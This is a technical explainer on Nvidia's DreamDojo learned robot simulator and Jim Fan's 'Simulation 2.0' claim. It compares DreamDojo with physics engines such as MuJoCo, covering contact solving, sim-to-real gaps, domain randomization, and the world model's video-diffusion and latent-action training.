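# Jim Fan's "Simulation 2.0": Nvidia's DreamDojo and learned simulators compared with physics engines for robot training

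## What did Jim Fan mean by "Simulation 2.0"?

DreamDojo is a neural network that predicts, as video, what a robot's camera would see if the robot carried out a given series of motor commands. The chipmaker Nvidia released it in February 2026. Robotics researchers usually call such a network a world model. A plainer name is "learned simulator", because a robot's control program can act in it and see the consequences without any robot moving, and because the network learned to make its predictions from recordings. The older kind of robot simulator uses a physics engine, software that computes motion from equations, shapes, masses and friction values that people supply.

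Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of AI and one of the three leads of the DreamDojo project, called the new network "Simulation 2.0". According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Fan said that time, wear, safety and resets hold back robots that learn in the real world. He presented DreamDojo as a way around these limits. It takes motor controls and generates what happens next in pixels, with "no engine, no meshes, no hand-authored dynamics".

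To simulate a kitchen drawer with a physics engine, a person has to provide those three items. A mesh is the drawer's surface represented as a net of small triangles. The dynamics are the rules and numbers that govern how the drawer moves, such as its mass and the friction in its runners. The engine is the program that calculates the motion from the mesh and the dynamics. DreamDojo instead needs a starting image and a list of commands. Its developers trained it on about 44,000 hours of first-person video of people doing things, then trained it further on recordings from one particular robot. Fan described this as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates".

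### How robots learn, and what slows them down

A robot's policy is the program, today usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. Developers train policies in two main ways. In learning from demonstration, a person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation), often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded movements. In reinforcement learning, or trial and error, the policy acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and training makes the better-rated actions more likely. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting situation. A reset returns the robot and its surroundings to a starting situation afterwards.

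The two methods often go together. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the order that language model developers settled on, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning. Both stages are slow on physical robots, for the reasons Fan listed.

Time is the easiest of the four to quantify. Text for training a language model already exists on the internet, but someone has to record the joint commands that make a robot hand close around a cup. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises a talk in which Fan said that teleoperation can produce at most 24 hours of data per robot per day and usually produces about three. AgiBot-World, among the largest robot datasets that developers of learned simulators have used, contains about 2,900 hours. At three hours a day, one robot would need more than two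 and a half years to record that much.

Trial and error takes even more time, because most early attempts fail and a physical robot must make them one after another in real time. Testing a finished policy is also slow. In *DreamDojo*, the paper that introduced the network, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a robot pack fruit into a bag from 20 different starting arrangements, at about 80 seconds each. Testing each version of the policy this way takes nearly half an hour, plus the time needed to lay out the fruit.

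Those minutes go to resets. After each attempt, a person has to empty the bag and put the pears and mangoes back where they were, and in some tasks the objects can't be restored, as with a cut vegetable or a spilled drink. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) similarly complains that each new task or environment can take substantial manual work and that failures on hardware are costly to recover from. World Labs had just acquired a robot-simulation company when it published this, so it had a reason to stress the point, but the complaint is common.

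Wear and safety matter most for reinforcement learning. Thousands of repetitions loosen gears and fray cables, which costs money and makes the data less consistent, since a worn joint no longer responds to a command as it did when new. A policy that learns by trial and error also has to try bad actions. These are harmless in a simulator, but a real arm can break the object it is handling, damage its own fingers or injure a bystander. Laboratories therefore limit the arm's speed and force and keep a person near the stop button, which reduces how much the robot can explore per hour.

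A physics engine already removes the limits of time, wear, safety and resets from the rollout itself. It runs many copies of a scene at once and restores a starting situation by reloading a few numbers, and nothing in it wears out or gets hurt. Fan's statement about those limits is therefore an argument for any kind of simulation over real hardware. Only his statement about doing without an engine, meshes and hand-authored dynamics favors a learned simulator over a conventional one.

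Both kinds of simulator have a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs on the robot. If the simulated drawer slides more easily than the real one, a policy may learn to pull too gently. In a physics engine, the cause might be a wrong friction value, which an engineer can look up and change. A learned simulator has no such value to correct, so engineers must instead use more or better recordings, or change how they train the simulator on them.

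### From digital twins to a simulator made of video

Fan had been working towards this argument for some time. In May 2025 he gave a talk at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital on what he called the Physical Turing Test, which asks whether an observer could tell if a person or a machine had tidied a room or cooked a meal. Much of the talk was about data. Boels retells the argument in *A Thousand Worlds and Species* without naming Fan. The argument is that teleoperation data is "human fuel", worse than the fossil fuel of internet text because it uses up people's working hours, and that robotics needs something like nuclear energy instead, namely simulation. Humanoid robots had gone through the equivalent of ten years of walking practice in two hours of simulation, with gravity, friction and weight varied between simulated worlds so that the policy would also work in the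 real one.

In Boels's account, "Simulation 1.0" is the digital twin, a one-to-one copy of a robot and its surroundings that people build by hand. Policies trained in such copies could run on real robots without further training, but the drawback was the labour, which Boels calls "very tedious and manual".

Fan then moved on to simulations made with the help of generative models. A summary of the recording, Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), describes a progression from digital twins to "digital cousins" and then "digital nomads". A digital cousin keeps the character of a real place without copying it exactly, so one kitchen can be the basis for many. For digital nomads, Fan turned from building scenes to video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise and are trained on a vast amount of internet footage. A robot could then practise in scenes that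 nobody had modelled.

The idea behind DreamDojo was thus public nine months before the release. It is less clear when Fan began using the label "Simulation 2.0". Neither Boels's account nor the summary of the recording applies "2.0" to the video models, but calling hand-built twins "1.0" strongly implies a successor, and Fan may well have been using the phrase before DreamDojo existed.

He returned to Sequoia's stage in April 2026 with a broader thesis, which he called the great parallel. Language models first learned to predict text, then learned from examples of useful behaviour, then improved through reinforcement learning. Robots would go through the same stages with the physical world in place of text. In Sugi's summary, DreamDojo comes in at the last stage, reinforcement learning. Companies spend heavily on programming environments where their language models can practise, and robots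 would need a comparable number of environments.

Fan proposed two sources of training environments. In the first, software turns a phone photo of a real place into a 3D scene with objects that a robot can handle, then creates many variations of the scene, called digital cousins, inside an ordinary simulation. The second is DreamDojo, which takes in continuous motor signals and returns images in real time. Fan said of it, "No physics equation, no graphics engine involved." He imagined reinforcement learning running on a few real robot stations, graphics hardware to process the scans, and large amounts of computing power for the learned simulators. He summed up the arrangement as "Compute now equals environment now equals data."

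That formula goes well beyond what the February paper demonstrated. Gao and colleagues showed three uses for DreamDojo: letting a person steer a simulated robot live, testing policies, and planning, in which a robot compares the predicted results of several possible actions before taking one. They did not use it to train policies by reinforcement learning, and they mention that use only when surveying other groups' work. In Sugi's summary, DreamDojo also returns "sensor states" along with images, but the network in the paper predicts only video. The April talk is better read as a plan for what learned simulators should become.

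Fan also acknowledged their faults in the same talk. He said of Veo 3, Google's video generator, that "if you're not looking, geometry is optional", and he called the result "physics slop". Nvidia sells the chips on which both kinds of simulator run. In October 2026 it also backed a startup that supplies computing power for world models, according to *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026).

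### What Nvidia released

Gao and colleagues submitted the paper on 6 February 2026. On 18 February the team released the code for pretraining and post-training, along with trained networks with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The release also included the recordings used to adapt DreamDojo to one humanoid robot, the Fourier GR-1, and the material for evaluating DreamDojo's predictions. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting.

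"Simulation 2.0" is Fan's own description of DreamDojo. The phrase appears neither in the paper, which he wrote with 29 co-authors, nor on the project's web page. Gao and colleagues call DreamDojo a "foundation world model" and write in their conclusion that they hope to "pave the way for general-purpose robot world models". They also report that the network does poorly on uncommon actions such as slapping or fast waving, that it shows only one camera view while leading policies use several, and that policies often have higher success rates in it than on the real robot.

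Fan said that all weights, code, the post-training dataset, the evaluation set and the paper were open, and the February release largely matches that description. The code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the weights are under Nvidia's own open model licence. The release list omits the code for distillation, the step that trains a faster copy of the network that runs in real time. It also omits DreamDojo-HV, the first-person video that Nvidia commissioned through crowdsourcing, which accounts for 43,827 of the 44,711 hours of pretraining video, or about 98 percent.

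Other laboratories can therefore run DreamDojo, test it and adapt it to their own robots, which is more than many companies allow. They cannot repeat the pretraining, so they cannot check for themselves how much of the network's ability comes from the human video. Few could afford to repeat it anyway, since Gao and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for pretraining and 128 for post-training.

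### Three claims to test

"Simulation 2.0" can mean that a learned simulator predicts well enough to be useful, that it removes the four limits of real hardware, or that it makes physics engines unnecessary. Fan committed to some of these claims much more strongly than to others.

In February, Fan said outright that people could already use DreamDojo for teleoperation, policy testing and planning, and Gao and colleagues ran experiments on each. Other researchers can check the claim by comparing predicted video with recordings of the real event, and a policy's success in the simulator with its success on the robot. Evidence that DreamDojo is useful for reinforcement learning, the use Fan stressed in April, would have to come from outside the DreamDojo paper.

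Fan claimed less about the four limits than the slogan suggests. He gave them as the reason for building DreamDojo, and The Decoder wrote that the network "tries to work around" them. VentureBeat also assumed that physical trials would continue, since it wrote of companies simulating a robot's behaviour extensively before committing to those costly trials. The limits still apply to DreamDojo's own recipe, because post-training requires recordings from the target robot, and Fan's April plan kept a few real robots in the loop. It remains to be measured how much a learned simulator reduces hardware time, damage, danger and tidying-up once its developers have collected those recordings and checked its predictions.

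DreamDojo runs without a physics engine, as Fan said, and this is true by construction. That robotics as a whole can now do without physics engines is an inference, though an understandable one, because version 2.0 of something ordinarily replaces 1.0. The newsletter writer atomsfrontier, in *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, thought DreamDojo raised the question of "whether you need a physics engine at all". Fan's own plans suggest that robotics still does. In an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*, he described a strategy that combined internet data, simulation and real-robot data, and in April 2026 he still gave ordinary simulation a place beside DreamDojo. Nvidia has also continued to release physics-simulation tools, most recently in November 2026, as Docca (2026) announced in *Practice Makes Precise*.

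Vedder accepts nearly the same parallel with language models as Fan but draws the opposite conclusion about which tools to use. The last research agenda in his title is reinforcement learning in simulations built from real scenes, and he specifies that these should be traditional simulations.

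## How does a physics engine simulate a robot, and where does it go wrong?

The traditional simulations that Vedder recommends run on physics engines, which advance a scene in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step, the engine calculates the forces from the current positions and speeds, then moves everything slightly. MuJoCo, an open-source engine common in robotics research, divides this work into 26 stages, which the *Computation* chapter of its documentation lists in order. Other engines follow much the same sequence. They differ mainly in how they treat contact, which is also where many of their errors arise.

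### One step of simulated time

The engine stores the state of the scene as two lists of numbers. The list q holds the angle of every joint and the position and orientation of every loose object, and the list v holds the matching velocities. If a scene contains one loose object and an arm with one ball joint and four hinges, v has 13 entries, one for each independent way the scene can move: three for the ball joint, four for the hinges and six for the object.

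From these lists the engine computes accelerations. The equation is Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration", extended to many connected bodies:

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

- a is the acceleration of each entry in v, which the engine has to find.
- M is the mass matrix. It replaces the single mass in Newton's law, and it changes with q because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
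- c collects gravity and the forces that come from motion itself, such as centrifugal force.
- τ is the applied force, mostly the motor torques, plus any springs and damping in the joints.
- f is the list of contact forces.
- J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that relates motion at the joints to motion at the points of contact. Its transpose, Jᵀ, converts a force on a fingertip into the torques that this force produces at the joints.

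When someone pushes a block across a table, M is the block's mass, c is its weight, τ is the push, and f is the table's upward support plus friction. The stored state and the motor commands determine every term except f and a.

To find f, the engine first has to know which objects are touching. Collision detection checks pairs of objects and, for each pair that touches or nearly does, returns the distance between them, the nearest point on each surface and the direction in which they would push each other apart. This calculation is fast for convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows, so MuJoCo replaces each mesh with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped. A mug treated this way becomes a solid lump that can't hold a spoon. To keep it hollow, someone has to divide it into convex pieces, which can be done with existing software. The contact points can also be wrong.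 *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight methods for generating them, in which none gave correct results in every test.

The contact solver then computes the forces from two rules. Surfaces can push each other but not pull, and only while they touch. Friction can resist sideways motion with a force of up to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. If that is enough to hold the surfaces still, they stick. Otherwise they slide, and friction opposes the motion at its limit. Since pressing on one corner of a box changes the load on the other three, the solver has to find all the forces together. The exact rules can also allow several motions from the same starting point, so many engines solve an easier, approximate problem.

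These simplifications produce visible errors. Beker and colleagues show that one of them makes a box lift off a table as it is pushed across. Another makes every contact slightly soft, so a pen held between two fingers creeps downward however hard the fingers press. MuJoCo's contact model uses both simplifications. PhysX, the engine in Nvidia's Isaac simulators, uses a different approximation, in which friction depends on the direction of sliding.

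MuJoCo's developers defend the softness by arguing that real materials deform, particularly the padded parts that robots use to touch things, and that an object resting on a soft surface would rise a little when pushed sideways. Beker and colleagues call the softened models the default for reinforcement learning, which needs vast numbers of fast and dependable steps, but recommend the exact rules for grasping and for moving objects within the hand. Training a robot hand by reinforcement learning falls under both recommendations.

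Once it has f, the engine solves the equation for a and integrates. It adds a times the step length to the old velocity, then adds the new velocity times the step length to the old position. If the policy uses a camera, a renderer draws the scene from the camera's viewpoint. MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo, does this by tracing light rays in many simulated worlds at once, with textures, lights and shadows. The engine doesn't use the image to compute the motion, whereas DreamDojo predicts only video.

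### How a wrong friction value becomes a sim-to-real gap

Suppose a robot pushes a 0.5 kg block along a table with a force of 3 newtons for half a second. The block weighs about 4.9 newtons, so if the friction coefficient is 0.4, friction resists with 1.96 newtons. The remaining 1.04 newtons accelerate the block, which moves 26 cm during the push. If the coefficient is 0.5, friction resists with 2.45 newtons, leaving 0.55, and the block moves only 14 cm.

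A 25 percent error in the friction coefficient has nearly halved the distance, because the motion depends on the difference between two forces of similar size, and a modest change in one of them changes that difference a great deal. If the robot pushed with 30 newtons, the same error would change the distance by less than 2 percent. If the coefficient were above about 0.61, the 3-newton push wouldn't move the block at all.

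The gap widens after the robot lets go. The block with less friction is moving almost twice as fast at that moment and loses speed more slowly, so it stops about 40 cm from where it started, while the other stops at 17 cm. A policy that learned in simulation to slide the block to a mark 40 cm away would leave it less than halfway there on the real table. This error comes mostly from the wrong friction value, since the integration rule above, with steps of two milliseconds, puts the block only about 1 mm too far along at the end of the push.

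*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested the same policies on a small robot arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Much of the trouble with the bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

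### What the engine gives a learner

A physics engine records the exact position of every object at every step. It also provides the force on each fingertip and the mass of each object, which a real robot would have to estimate from noisy sensors or could not measure at all. Researchers call this information privileged state. It makes scoring simple, because the reward for pushing a block to a mark can be calculated from the distance between them. On a real table, someone would have to set up a tracking camera or judge each attempt by eye.

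Resets are also exact, so an experimenter can repeat an attempt with a different action or friction value and see what changed the outcome. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cautions that such experiments show how the model behaves, and that the findings apply to a real material only after someone has checked the model against measurements.

MuJoCo computes an identical next step from an identical saved state, but its developers guarantee this only for the same software version on the same computer architecture. Contact magnifies tiny numerical differences, as it does physical ones in the real world, so the same sequence of commands may end differently on another machine.

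Physics engines gain speed by running many copies of a simulation in parallel. According to *Physical AI*, Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor, was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier systems that simulated on ordinary processors, and four-legged robots learned to walk in it within minutes. MuJoCo Warp is likewise designed to maximize the total number of steps per second across all its parallel worlds. By comparison, the fast version of DreamDojo generates almost eleven frames a second, according to atomsfrontier.

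The drawback of so much practice is that reinforcement learning also rewards behaviour that works only because of an error in the engine. A policy might push a part through a surface it should rest against, or benefit from a push that comes only from numerical jitter. *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful attempts with smaller time steps or slightly altered contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer works.

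### The standard recipe

In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, the notes to a 2026 Stanford lecture, Liu describes the usual procedure. Developers build or choose a simulator, create many parallel copies of the task and train a policy by reinforcement learning. They commonly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a fresh batch of attempts, adjusts the policy by a limited amount and repeats. They then reduce the sim-to-real gap with some mix of randomization, adaptation and real measurements, and put the policy on the robot.

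Privileged state helps during training, but the finished policy has to work without it. One solution is to train a teacher policy that receives the friction and the object's exact position, then train a student to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. The student receives a short history of sensor readings, from which it can learn to detect a slipping foot or a heavy load. Another solution is to give the privileged state only to the critic, a second network used only during training to estimate how well an attempt is going.

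Domain randomization deals with numbers that nobody knows exactly. Let e stand for all the uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay. Training draws a new e for each simulated world from a chosen distribution p and looks for the policy π with the best average score R:

maximise E[R(π, e)], with e drawn from p

For the block, p might vary the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.6. No fixed push moves the block to the mark at every value in that range, so a policy that scores well has to track the block and adjust its push. Randomization therefore favours policies that use feedback, which are also the most likely to work when a simulated parameter is wrong.

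If p covers too narrow a range, the real table may lie outside it. If the range is too wide, the policy becomes overly cautious because it is trained for tables that don't exist. According to the monograph, parameters should vary as they do in reality, so an object's mass should stay constant throughout an attempt while sensor noise changes with every reading. Developers can vary whole scenes in the same way. *Physical AI* reports an experiment in which policies trained in a set of digital cousins succeeded in the original real scene 90 percent of the time, against 25 percent for policies trained in a single faithful twin.

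Parameter fitting, which engineers call system identification, reduces the uncertainty itself. The robot carries out some motions, and engineers search for the parameters with which the simulator best reproduces the recording. With x for the measured state and u for the command at each moment t, the fitted value is

e* = the e that minimises Σₜ | xₜ₊₁ − sim(xₜ, uₜ, e) |²

where sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state.

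The recorded motion has to distinguish the effects of one parameter from those of another. If the block moves 14 cm during the push, its friction coefficient might be 0.5. But a 0.6 kg block with a coefficient of 0.4 would move almost exactly as far, and repeating the same push would not show which it was. Watching the block coast would, because the rate at which a sliding block slows down depends on friction and not on mass. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, the lecture to which Liu's notes belong, Shi presents SPI-Active, a method that applies this idea to legged robots by choosing the motions that provide the most information about the unknown parameters. atomsfrontier reports 42 to 63 percent lower error in locomotion than with passively collected data.

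Fitting parameters can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Shi separates wrong parameters, such as a wrong mass, from missing effects, such as complicated airflow or the bending of a supposedly rigid limb. To correct for missing effects, engineers often train a small neural network on real recordings. ASAP, one such method, learned to adjust the motor commands of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid so that it moved as the real one had. The developers then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. *Physical AI* describes an evaluation in which the G1 followed agile motions more accurately with ASAP than with parameter fitting or domain randomization. Such a correction may still fail at speeds and loads absent from the recordings.

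Ordinary simulation thus already includes learning from recordings, which makes Fan's two generations less distinct. Shi numbers the stages differently, with reinforcement learning in a full physics simulator as "Sim2Real 2.0", calibration with real data as 3.0, and world models as a future 4.0.

### What people have to supply, and what engines do badly

Besides meshes, masses and friction values, a training scene needs objects of consistent size and data on how each object's mass is distributed. A cabinet also needs hinges in the right places and limits on how far its doors open. *Physical AI* notes that a photorealistic cabinet with a misplaced hinge adds visual variety but nothing that a policy can practise on. Language-model agents have begun to do some of this scene-building.

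Developers must also specify the task's starting positions, reward and test for success, and they can get any of these wrong. For example, a test may count a plug as inserted because it has reached the right depth, even though a real plug would fall out. Shi considers rewards relatively simple to design for walking and hard for skilled handling. For a walking robot, developers can reward moving at the requested speed without falling over. It is much less obvious how to score the intermediate stages of tying a knot.

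Physics engines simulate rigid parts joined by hinges well. Cloth, cables, food and soft tissue are harder because they change shape, so the simulator has to track the deformation at many points. One technique, Incremental Potential Contact, guarantees under certain assumptions that simulated soft objects never pass through each other, but someone still has to measure how stiff a particular sponge is before the simulated forces mean much. Rigid-body engines also omit the flow of liquids. Touch sensors that work through a deforming rubber skin are hard to simulate well too.

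Producing realistic images used to be a major obstacle, but simulated images now look more like real ones. SplatSim replaces the usual rendered surfaces with Gaussian splats, clouds of soft-edged coloured blobs reconstructed from photographs of a real scene. According to *Physical AI*, policies trained only on SplatSim's images succeeded in 86 percent of real-world trials, against 97.5 percent for policies trained on real data. SplatSim still used a conventional engine for the physics, so its more realistic images did not correct wrong mass or friction values.

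### Why walking reached real robots before handling did

Two well-known results from 2019 transferred policies from simulation to real robots. A four-legged robot walked with a policy trained in a simulation that used a neural network to imitate its motors, and a robot hand from OpenAI manipulated a Rubik's cube after training in simulation with increasingly wide randomization. The hand succeeded in six of ten trials on cubes that needed 15 turns and in two of ten on the hardest cubes. The cube had built-in sensors, and a separate program chose the turns. *Physical AI* describes transfer without any real-world training as now routine for legged robots, while manipulation usually still needs some real data.

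A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, whose masses, joints and motors its developers can measure or look up. The ground is usually rigid, and the feet touch it at only a few places at a time. If a foot slips slightly, the next step can correct the error. A robot that handles things has to deal with objects whose mass and friction are unknown, through many contacts that form and break as the fingers move. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, points out that the equations of motion change each time a contact is made or lost, and that the hand often hides the object from the camera. Handling also requires more precision. For example, a peg that is a millimetre off may not enter its hole, while a foot can land a centimetre to one side on a wide stair.

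Current results for walking are strong. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 4,096 simulated copies of an AgiBot X2 humanoid on a single consumer graphics card, then ran it on the real robot without further training. The robot went up and down stairs in all 40 trials. It crossed a 90 cm gap in 17 of 20 attempts and climbed a 45 cm platform in 19 of 20, although training included gaps of at most 80 cm and platforms of at most 40 cm. Outdoors, it walked 1.3 km in 40 minutes without a reset. The policy's only visual input was a depth image of 36 by 36 pixels, which records distances but not the colours and textures that are hard to render faithfully.

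In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), another humanoid cleared single obstacles in 29 of 30 trials and completed four of five longer courses, again with no training in the real world.

*Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) is a useful case for handling because it reports many trials. A robot arm inserted 3D-printed pegs into holes using only readings from its joints and gripper, with no camera or force sensor. Its policy, trained entirely in simulation, had learned to press the peg against the surface and sweep until it dropped in. The robot succeeded in 173 of 237 trials, or 73 percent. The rate was 66 percent on a peg with only half a millimetre of room on each side, a tighter fit than any in training. Each trial began with the peg already in the gripper and touching the surface near the hole, so the robot didn't have to find it or pick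 it up.

In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot with a dexterous hand had to pick up a part before inserting it, with a camera tracking the part's position. It succeeded in all ten insertions with 10 mm of clearance, nine of ten with 2 mm and six of ten with 0.5 mm. Most failures came during the final contact, when the hand can block the camera's view and errors in simulated contact matter most. *Physical AI* describes a related fault of soft contact models, which can let a simulated part slide into place where the real one would jam.

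Some handling tasks transfer better. In *ArtManip* (2026), a robot hand opened and closed staplers and other hinged objects, completing at least one full cycle in 257 of 300 real-world attempts, even though the simulated objects were built from simple shapes that differed considerably from the real ones. *DEXTERA* (2026) tested a broader set of tasks. Three kinds of policy trained only in simulation averaged 62 percent success in simulation, but between 16 and 37 percent on physical robots. The two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable, because their tasks and definitions of success differ. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers on dexterous hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

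The same survey found that 54 of the 113 methods used reinforcement learning with privileged state in a simulator. Most newer papers on hands instead use methods that learn from human demonstrations, including 22 of the 34 from 2025 and 8 of the 13 that Abuelsamen had collected from 2026. These methods avoid the difficulty of writing a reward, but they need people to collect data, a slow process that simulation was supposed to reduce.

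## How does DreamDojo turn motor commands into video?

Video of people working with their hands is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations, and the drawers, cups and cloths in it obey the same physics. But the video doesn't include motor commands, so Gao and colleagues first trained DreamDojo on human video with substitute commands inferred from the footage. They then trained it further on one robot's real commands, and finally trained a faster copy.

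### Predicting the next state

The task fits on one line:

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the robot's action and s′ is the next state. The expression p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The sign ~ means the network draws one of those states at random.

DreamDojo's state is what the camera shows, whereas a physics engine's state is a list of positions and velocities. An image of a closed drawer doesn't show how heavy the drawer is or whether its runners stick, so the prediction depends on how similar-looking drawers moved in the training video. The network samples each prediction, so the drawer may stick in one run and slide in the next, even with the same image and commands.

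A single image doesn't show speed either. The full version of DreamDojo predicts a little over a second of video from one image, then starts the next stretch from the last image it predicted. If a ball is rolling at that moment, the next prediction starts from a still picture of a ball.

### The video generator underneath

Gao and colleagues built DreamDojo from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator that Nvidia released in October 2025. It generates video that might follow from a text description and, optionally, some images. Nvidia (2025) reports in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* that it cut 35 million hours of raw video into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 200 million for training. The clips show traffic, people, nature and robots, among other subjects, so the generator could produce plausible motion before anyone trained it on motor commands. Nvidia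 also sped up recordings of slow robots to give them all a similar pace, which makes dropped objects in those clips fall too fast.

The generator works on compressed video. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress video and restore it, turns the frames into smaller arrays of numbers called latents. Nvidia used the autoencoder from *Wan* (2025), an openly available family of video generators. It shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. According to *Latent Bridge* (2026), it compresses the first frame alone and each later group of four frames together, and stores 16 numbers at each position.

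DreamDojo trains on clips of 13 frames at 640 by 480 pixels, or about 12 million colour values. Compression turns each clip into four latent frames of 80 by 60 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. That makes 307,200 numbers, 39 times fewer than in the original clip. The compressed sizes are correct if the model uses version 2.1 of the Wan autoencoder, which Nvidia names. Gao and colleagues name version 2.2 but give the same fourfold compression in time.

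To generate video, the network starts with random noise in place of the latent frames it has to predict, and removes the noise in many small steps. It learns to do this by flow matching. Training takes a clean latent x from a real video, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them at a random noise level t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) x + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean video, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The direction from the video to the noise is v = ε − x, which researchers call the velocity, although it has nothing to do with how fast objects move. The network u receives the mixture, the noise level and any conditions c, such as a starting image, and learns to predict v. Its loss, the error that training reduces, is

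L_flow = E ‖u(xₜ, t, c) − v‖²

where E is the average over videos, noise and noise levels.

If the clean value is a single number, 2, and the noise is −1, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. A network that predicts this velocity can recover the clean value by subtracting half of it from the mixture: 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.

When the network generates a video, one jump is rarely enough. If the noise is strong, many different videos could lie behind it, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of them all. If a drawer could either open or stick, that average is a blurry image. The network therefore takes a small step, predicts again from the slightly cleaner mixture, and repeats this until it gradually settles on one outcome.

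Nvidia supplies the starting image by putting its clean latent in the first position and marking it as given. Separate layers take in a text description, but Gao and colleagues leave the text empty, so DreamDojo works from images and actions alone. Nvidia's information page for the smaller version, *Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B*, warns that objects may disappear or change shape and that the generator may misrepresent physical laws. DreamDojo's training has to correct these faults as well as add action control.

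### Did any of the video come from an engine?

Even with no engine inside it, DreamDojo could have learned some physics second-hand, from video that an engine had rendered.

Nvidia's filters for Cosmos-Predict2.5 removed video games, animations and cartoons from the general video collection because their physics is unrealistic. The company prepared its videos of robots, driving, workplaces, people and physical effects separately, with fewer filters. The robot collections it lists, such as AgiBot, Bridge and DROID, are mainly recordings of real robots.

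*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which introduced the earlier video generator Cosmos-Predict1, classed 4 percent of that model's training video as "synthetically rendered". An Nvidia page describes the smaller Cosmos-Predict2.5 as developed from Cosmos-Predict2, the generation in between, but doesn't list the training videos for either. Some rendered footage may therefore have influenced DreamDojo through these earlier models, though its share was probably small. The 44,711 hours of video that Gao and colleagues added all show real people.

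### Stage one: video of people

The pretraining video comes from three collections.

| Collection | Hours | Clips | How people recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-lab | 55 | 13,900 | At a laboratory table, wearing gloves and trackers that measured their hands |
| EgoDex | 829 | 30,000 | With Apple Vision Pro headsets, which also tracked their fingers |
| DreamDojo-HV | 43,827 | 1,135,000 | Through crowdsourcing, in homes, shops, factories, schools and offices |

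Gao and colleagues sampled the three collections in a ratio of 1 to 2 to 10 during training, rather than in proportion to their size, so an hour of In-lab video came up about 80 times as often as an hour of DreamDojo-HV.

The paper gives two very different scene counts: more than 9,869 unique scenes in the text, and 1,135,000 for DreamDojo-HV in a table. The second figure is exactly the number of clips, so the table evidently counts every clip as a new scene. Gao and colleagues repeat on the project's web page that their collection has 2,000 times more scenes than the previous largest dataset. This is true only if the larger figure is compared with the 564 scenes in DROID. With the smaller figure, the advantage is still large, at about 17 times.

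The DreamDojo paper also claims 96 times more skills, but its table lists 6,015 against 87 for AgiBot-World, which is 69 times more. A language model estimated the 6,015 from the clips' descriptions. The claim of 15 times more hours matches the table.

### Commands inferred from pixels

Gloves and headsets measured hand positions for only 2 percent of these hours. Gao and colleagues decided against using existing software to estimate hand positions from ordinary video because it misses arm and body movements and often fails when a hand is hidden or the camera moves. They instead used latent actions, each a vector of 32 numbers that represents what changed between two successive frames.

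Shenyuan Gao, the first author of the DreamDojo paper, had worked on the idea before in *AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *AdaWorld* trains two networks together. An encoder takes a frame f and the next frame f′ and produces a vector â. A decoder is trained to reconstruct f′ from f and â.

In DreamDojo's version, the vector has 32 numbers and each frame has 230,400 colour values, so the vector is far too small to hold a copy of f′. The decoder already has the cabinet, the hand and the lighting from f, but it lacks the change between the frames, for instance that the hand moved back and the drawer came out by a centimetre. The encoder can therefore reduce the reconstruction error most by using the vector for that change. Engineers call this kind of limit an information bottleneck.

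Training maximises the average of

log p(f′ | â, f) − β D_KL( q(â | f, f′) ‖ p(â) )

The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the next frame well. In the second, q is the encoder's output, which gives a range of likely values for each of the 32 numbers, and p(â) is a fixed bell curve. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. An encoder whose output didn't depend on the frames could match the bell curve perfectly, so the term penalizes the encoder for passing on information about them, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

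Gao, Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors couldn't represent the variety of changes between frames when β was at its standard value of 1. Removing the penalty risked mixing information about the scene into the action vectors. For DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues set β to one millionth.

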